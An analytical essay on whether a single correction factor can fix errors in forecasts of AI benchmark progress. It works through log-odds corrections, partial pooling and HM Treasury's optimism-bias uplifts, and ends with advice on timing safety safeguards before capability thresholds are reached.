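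| OpenAI AI self-improvement, High | Researchers gain the equivalent of a skilled assistant | Agentic benchmarks | Judgement after scores pass indicative thresholds | Not reached |
| Anthropic AI research | AI replaces researchers or causes a sustained doubling of pace | Internal measures of pace and outside testing | Measured acceleration or ability to replace staff | Not reached as of September 2026 |

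## Can one correction factor serve both kinds of forecast?

A correction factor is useful only if it makes the next forecast more accurate. Correcting the AI Digest survey's forecasts by the size of the 2022 error on MATH makes the Cybench forecast more accurate, but makes the FrontierMath, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified forecasts less accurate. A separate factor for agentic benchmarks does little better, because it is based on three errors that aren't all in the same direction.

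### Four possible corrections

In the formulas below, f is the forecast, y is the result, and s is the score when the forecast was made. T is the predicted time until a model reaches a given level. Each correction adjusts a new forecast by a number derived from past errors.

| Correction | New forecast | Number taken from a past error |
|---|---|---|
| Add points | f + a | a = y − f |
| Multiply the gain | s + m × (f − s) | m = (y − s) / (f − s) |
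| Shift the log-odds | odds of f × exp(d) | d = ln(odds of y) − ln(odds of f) |
| Rescale time | T / r | r = forecast time / actual time |

Adding a fixed number of points can push a forecast outside the range of 0% to 100%. The crowd's MATH forecast was 37.6 points too low, and adding 37.6 to the survey's 88% for SWE-bench Verified gives 125.6%. Capping the result at 100% avoids an impossible score but still predicts a perfect one on a benchmark with faulty tests.

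Multiplying the forecast gain can also give a score above 100%. On Cybench, respondents expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47, so m is 1.74. Applying that multiplier to the 33-point gain respondents expected on SWE-bench Verified gives a predicted score of 112%. The multiplier is also unstable when the forecast gain is small. On MATH, the crowd expected a gain of about 6 points and models gained 43, so the multiplier is 7.6. If the crowd had forecast a score of 10% instead of 12.7%, the multiplier would have been about 14.

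No positive multiplier can correct a forecast when the result moves in the opposite direction. In the Active Site trial, the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected imply that AI would raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, but the observed difference was −1.4 points. The multiplier would have to be −1.4/15, or about −0.09. A negative multiplier would be absurd as a general rule, because the more people expected a better model to help, the more harm the corrected forecast would predict. The trial was also so small that even the sign of this multiplier is uncertain.

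A shift in log-odds always gives an answer between 0% and 100%, and it can turn a forecast gain into a loss. The trial forecasts imply that AI would multiply the odds of success by 2.7, while the observed figure was 0.78, a shift of −1.25. The weaknesses of this method are less obvious:

- It doesn't work from a score of exactly 0% or 100%, where log-odds are infinite. A single yes-or-no event has the same problem, so three changes to OpenAI's risk ratings can't supply a shift directly.
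- A negative shift can predict the impossible. If the record is 80% and the forecast is 85%, the SWE-bench Verified error of −0.55 lowers the forecast to 77%, but a record can't fall.
- It takes no account of a ceiling below 100%, such as the one that faulty questions create.

Rescaling time suits forecasts of dates. The AI Futures Project calculated an overall pace of 0.65 for its scenario. At that pace, an event forecast for 24 months from now moves to 37 months from now, while a pace of 1.5 would move it to 16 months.

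Applying a pace to scores requires an assumption about the path between the start and the forecast. On Cybench, a straight line gives a pace of 1.74, the same as the gain multiplier, while a straight line in log-odds gives 1.93. Applying these paces to SWE-bench Verified, each with its own kind of line, gives scores of 112% and 97% respectively. The pace also varies between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, even though coding scores were behind. This method also fails on the Active Site trial, because changing the pace along a rising path cannot produce a result below the starting point.

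### Applying the MATH error to other forecasts

Of the four methods, a shift in log-odds is the fairest to test on percentage scores, because it can't push a forecast above 100%. The MATH forecast of 12.7% gives odds of 0.127/0.873, or 0.145, and the result of 50.3% gives odds of 1.012. The ratio of the two is 6.96, so the shift in log-odds is its natural logarithm, 1.94.

To correct the Cybench forecast, we convert 62% to odds of 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, and multiply by 6.96 to get 11.35. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 11.35/12.35, or 91.9%. The next table shows the same correction for the survey's other percentage forecasts.

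| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in log-odds | Corrected forecast | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +1.03 | 91.9% | −0.91 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 | 91.3% | −1.37 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 | 98.1% | −2.49 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 | 82.3% | −1.91 |

The correction halves the Cybench error in percentage points, from 20 to 10, but barely reduces it in log-odds. It makes the other three forecasts much worse. Across all four, the average size of the error rises from 0.54 to 1.67 in log-odds, and from 10 to 22 in percentage points. The worst corrected forecast in percentage points is for FrontierMath, which is exam-style like MATH, so the mismatch between exams and agentic work doesn't fully explain the errors.

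MATH is an extreme case. Without Minerva's last-minute result, the error would have been about −0.7, and correcting for it would have lowered every forecast. The same crowd's error on MMLU was more moderate, at +0.44. Correcting for that error instead moves the forecasts for Cybench to 71.8% and OSWorld to 70.1%, closer to the results, but moves those for FrontierMath to 51.0% and SWE-bench Verified to 92.0%, further away. The average error is then 0.53, almost exactly what it was without any correction.

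These tests apply a correction factor from one crowd to another, and from 2022 to 2025. Testing on Hypermind's own forecasts for June 2023 removes most of that difference. Adding the previous year's MATH error to the new MATH forecast raises it from 64.1% to 92.5%. The result was 69.6%, so an underprediction of 5.5 points becomes an overprediction of about 23. On MMLU, adding the previous year's error helps, raising the forecast from 72.5% to 80.4% and reducing the error from 13.9 points to 6.0.

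The correction probably fails on MATH because forecasters had already raised their forecasts after Minerva, so adding last year's error adjusts for the same underestimate twice. A correction estimated from past errors is most useful when forecasters keep making the same mistake, and it can be hard to know whether they have until the result is in.

### A separate factor for agentic benchmarks

The obvious alternative is to correct agentic forecasts using only errors on agentic benchmarks. For the three with percentage scores, the average is:

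(1.03 + 0.57 − 0.55) / 3 = +0.35

That correction would multiply the odds of every forecast by about 1.4 and raise a forecast of 50% to 59%. But the three errors have a standard deviation of 0.81, so the standard error of their average is 0.81/√3, or 0.47. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to +2.4, with zero well inside it. The data are therefore compatible with a correction that lowers a 50% forecast to 16% and with one that raises it to 91%.

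Even this calculation treats the three errors as independent draws from a larger population of agentic benchmarks, although nobody picked the benchmarks at random.

A rough test is to correct the forecast for each benchmark using the average error on the other two. The Cybench forecast hardly changes, because the errors on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified cancel out. The OSWorld forecast improves, rising from 60% to 65.6%. The SWE-bench Verified forecast rises from 88% to 94.2%, which nearly doubles its error to 13 points. The average error in log-odds grows from 0.71 to 0.90, so the correction makes the forecasts less accurate on average.

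This result is what we should expect from so few errors. Suppose a class of forecasts has a true bias b, and individual errors scatter around it with standard deviation σ. Without a correction, the expected squared error is b² + σ². Correcting with the average of n independent past errors removes b² but adds σ²/n, because the average is itself uncertain. A correction therefore helps, on average, only if:

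|b| > σ / √n

For the agentic benchmarks, the right-hand side is 0.47 and the best estimate of the bias is 0.35, so a full correction would probably add more error than it removed. If the average and spread stayed the same, it would take about 22 independent benchmarks for the estimated bias to reach twice its standard error.

Forecasters should fix known mistakes before applying a correction factor. With the correct starting score and the same forecast gain in log-odds, the Cybench error would have been about +0.61 and the average for the three benchmarks +0.21. A forecaster who checks the latest score and also applies the full +0.35 corrects for the starting-score mistake twice.

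### Partial pooling

Forecasters don't have to choose between one factor for everything and an entirely separate factor for each class. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, combines the two by drawing each class's average towards the overall average. It draws a class with little data further than one with a lot:

pooled estimate = w × class average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

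Here n is the number of errors in the class, σ is the spread of errors within a class, and τ is the spread of the true biases between classes. If the true biases differ a lot, τ is large, w is close to 1, and each class's correction is close to its own average error. If they hardly differ, w is close to 0 and all classes get nearly the same correction.

A small example uses five exam errors (Hypermind's four from 2022 and 2023, and FrontierMath), the three agentic errors and the forecast for the AI group in the Active Site trial. The spread within each benchmark class is about 0.8, so σ is 0.8. The value of τ, 0.4, is a guess. The ratio σ²/τ² is then 4, and the overall average, which gives more weight to classes with more data, is +0.14.

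| Class | Number of errors | Class average | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 5 | +0.71 | 0.56 | +0.45 |
| Agentic benchmarks | 3 | +0.35 | 0.43 | +0.23 |
| Laboratory trial | 1 | −1.91 | 0.20 | −0.27 |

For the agentic benchmarks, for instance, the calculation is 0.43 × 0.35 + 0.57 × 0.14, or +0.23. The laboratory estimate changes most because it comes from a single trial, and one large error doesn't show that every laboratory forecast will be equally wrong.

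The example's weakness is its value of τ, because three classes, one with only a single error, can't establish how much true biases differ. If τ were 1 instead of 0.4, the laboratory estimate would be −1.21, and applying it to another forecast of 27% would give 10% instead of 22%. Partial pooling makes the assumption about τ explicit, which is better than choosing a factor by feel, but it can't replace the missing data.

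Whether a correction factor works also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. A hands-on trial with novices and a trial with experienced programmers both count as tests of practical outcomes, but a correction for one may not suit the other. Log-odds don't apply to the programmers' completion times, so the two errors need a common scale before anyone can pool them.

### The Treasury's corrections for building projects

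The British government has corrected different classes of forecast by different amounts for more than 20 years. Officials who plan public projects tend to underestimate costs and delays, so HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, tells them to raise their estimates by a percentage that depends on the type of project. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists these percentages. Planners start with the upper values, which are shown below.

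| Project type | Added to cost | Added to construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 54% |
| Outsourcing | 41%, on operating costs | No figure |

A specialist hospital counts as a non-standard building, so planners add 51% to their cost estimate, which raises £100 million to £151 million. They can reduce this uplift by showing that they have dealt with common causes of overruns. In HM Treasury's example, measures such as hiring only contractors with a record of similar work and using a design that has already succeeded elsewhere cut the uplift to 39%. An AI forecaster who has checked the starting score, the scoring rule and the benchmark version could reasonably reduce a correction in the same way.

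For mixed projects, HM Treasury also weights each part's uplift by its share of the cost. A building that is 30% non-standard and 70% standard gets an uplift of 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 24%, or about 32%. The same method could give FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro a correction between those for exams and agentic benchmarks, although the shares would be a matter of judgement.

The uplifts come from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), in which the engineering consultancy compared planned and actual results for 50 large projects from the previous 20 years. It first grouped the projects by sector, such as health, prisons and transport. Prisons overran about as much as hospitals, so it regrouped the projects by how unusual the construction was. The categories "exam" and "agentic" in AI forecasting may need similar revision, because people chose them before they had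 many errors to compare.

Fifty projects were too few to give every type a reliable figure. Mott MacDonald recorded an average cost overrun of 214% for equipment and development, but one project strongly affected that average. It also found longer delays in standard civil engineering (34%) than in non-standard work (15%), yet it recommended a smaller uplift for standard work (20%) than for non-standard (25%). The company based its table of uplifts partly on past errors and partly on recent changes in how the government managed projects.

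Better data later supported a much lower value for one of these figures. In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Global Projects published *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, which includes 5,303 information technology projects. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, compared its results with the uplifts the Department for Transport was using. The department added 200% to estimates for early-stage IT projects, but the larger dataset supported only 69%. A £10 million estimate would become £30 million with the first uplift and £16.9 million with the second. De Reyck and colleagues thought the 200% might never have been accurate.

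A class can also need different corrections for different purposes. Measured against the final business case, the median IT project in the larger dataset had no cost overrun, but the mean overrun was 42% because a minority of projects went far over budget. De Reyck and colleagues recommend the mean for economic decisions. The same would apply to forecasts of a benchmark whose scores occasionally jump.

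Even the direction of the bias can depend on which cases are sampled. Across 211 IT projects worldwide, benefits were on average 21% higher than planned, whereas in 16 British ones they were 29% lower. Using the worldwide figure to correct a British project's forecast would have moved it in the wrong direction.

### What the Treasury has that AI forecasters lack

The most obvious difference is the number of outcomes. The transport dataset covers 7,043 projects, including 977 roads and 355 railways, while the survey had three agentic benchmarks with percentage scores. Oxford Global Projects suggests that 20 to 30 similar past projects are enough for meaningful results. De Reyck and colleagues want better evidence for that rule, but three is far below even that minimum.

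Project cost estimates also err more consistently in one direction than AI forecasts do. About seven in ten of the railways and eight in ten of the roads went over their cost estimates. This may be partly because people who want a project approved benefit from making it look cheap, and that incentive remains from one project to the next. AI forecasters have no comparable reason to keep their numbers low, and their errors on the same benchmark can switch between overestimates and underestimates within a year.

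The projects are also more independent of one another. Inflation or a change in the law can affect many at once, but a difficult tunnel in one country doesn't usually raise the price of a road in another. One new AI model can change the top scores on several benchmarks in the same week. Project costs also share a unit, so a planner can compare an overrun in 1990 with one in 2010 after adjusting for inflation. AI benchmark results are harder to compare over time because benchmarks saturate, their questions change, and some disappear.

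Finally, the planners make their estimates at defined stages. The Department for Transport's uplift for roads was 44% at the first business case, 15% at the second and 3% at the last. An AI equivalent would need separate corrections for forecasts made one year and three years ahead, which would split an already tiny dataset.

Mott MacDonald couldn't recommend uplifts for shortfalls in benefits, partly because many business cases had not clearly stated what benefits they expected. HM Treasury therefore sets no percentage for these shortfalls and asks planners how far the benefits could fall before the project was no longer worthwhile, and how likely that is. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) also tells public bodies to measure their own average errors on similar proposals, and allows the generic figures only for those that have no such evidence. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations*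 (2026) still applies one of these figures, the 66% uplift, to a hypothetical piece of infrastructure.

### The case for a single factor

There are serious arguments for using one factor anyway. So few forecasts have been graded that splitting them into classes makes each average noisier. A single factor uses every error, so a forecaster with only one agentic result can also draw on the errors in exam forecasts.

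Progress on different benchmarks may also have a common cause, such as the shared capability that Epoch AI suggests. If forecasters misjudge that capability, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction across benchmarks, and a difference in forecast error between exams and agentic tasks in a small sample could be due to chance.

Using one published factor for every forecast also leaves less room for dispute and manipulation. With separate factors, people can argue for a long time about whether FrontierMath is an exam, and someone who wants a high or low forecast can choose the class that gives it.

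A small common factor appears to help slightly in the survey. Forecasts on the four percentage benchmarks were too low by an average of 0.27 in log-odds. Adding 0.27 to every forecast reduces the average absolute error from 10.1 to about 9.0 percentage points, although the forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified get worse. In log-odds, the average absolute error falls only from 0.54 to 0.53. Both figures overstate the benefit, because the factor was chosen using the same results it was tested on.

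A common cause of error is a better reason to correct forecasts of general capability than to correct forecasts of scores, because the same unexpected change in capability affects some benchmarks more than others. A forecaster could correct the capability forecast first and then convert it into a score for each benchmark. That would still be one correction factor, but its effect would vary between benchmarks. It couldn't correct both forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low, or account for the user's skill in a laboratory trial.

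Prieto's tournament provides the best evidence against pooling all forecasts. A single correction factor estimated from all its questions would have been close to zero, leaving forecasts of benchmarks too low and forecasts of computing power and paper counts too high. When Prieto compared benchmarks with each of the other three groups in a regression, all three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Classes can therefore matter when there are enough questions to detect the differences, but the tournament had no agentic tasks, so we can't tell from it whether exams and agentic tasks are the right classes.

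On current data, it is better to leave the central estimate of an agentic forecast unchanged unless there is a specific, known mistake to fix. A correction factor for exam forecasts has somewhat more support, since Hypermind's forecasts were too low all four times. But it would be risky to apply that factor to a different crowd, or to people who have already raised their forecasts after seeing a recent jump.

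### What a forecaster can do now

Forecasters can use past errors to adjust a forecast of a dangerous capability threshold without a universal correction factor. The first step is to specify whether the event is an ability, a test score or a particular company's announcement, because a correction based on past test-score forecasts applies directly only to test scores.

The next step is to look for similar forecasts. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* recommends taking an "outside view" of project costs, which means basing an adjustment on what happened in similar past cases instead of on the details of the current one. For a declaration that depends mostly on question scores, the closest match is past errors in forecasting exam scores. For a threshold that depends on attacks against real software, there are hardly any graded forecasts, and it is better to say so than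 to borrow a correction factor from MMLU.

A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of the bias should widen the interval instead of moving its centre. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 50% on an agentic test, with an 80% interval from 35% to 65%. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.48 in log-odds, but past errors on agentic benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.8. Using 0.8 widens the interval to between 26% and 74%. This correction applies only to forecasters whose intervals are too narrow. In the survey, more than 85% of the individual intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the result, so some people's intervals are already wide enough.

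Planners can also ask how wrong a forecast could be before the plan fails, which is HM Treasury's question for cases without an uplift. Suppose the median forecast for a threshold is 24 months away and the necessary safeguards take 10 months to build. If work starts today, the safeguards will be late only if progress runs at more than 24/10, or 2.4 times, the forecast pace. If work waits a year, the safeguards won't be ready until month 22, and they will be late if progress runs at more than 24/22, or about 1.1 times, the forecast pace. Few AI forecasts have been accurate enough to support the second plan.

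The costs of being early and late are rarely equal. Safeguards that arrive too soon may waste money and delay useful products, while those that arrive too late may leave a dangerous model unprotected. If each month early costs E and each month late costs L, the date with the lowest expected cost is the one by which the chance that the threshold has already arrived is:

E / (E + L)

If being a month late does as much harm as being a month early, planners should aim to be ready by the median forecast date, which leaves a 50% chance of being late. If being late does nine times as much harm, they should be ready by the lower end of an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance.

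In that case, uncertainty about the size and sign of the bias changes the plan even if the central forecast stays the same. With a median forecast of 24 months and an 80% interval from 13 to 46 months, planners for whom late safeguards are nine times as bad as early ones should be ready in 13 months. If they decide that past errors justify widening the interval to 9 to 67 months, they should be ready in 9 months. If early safeguards were the worse mistake, the same widening would be a reason to wait longer.
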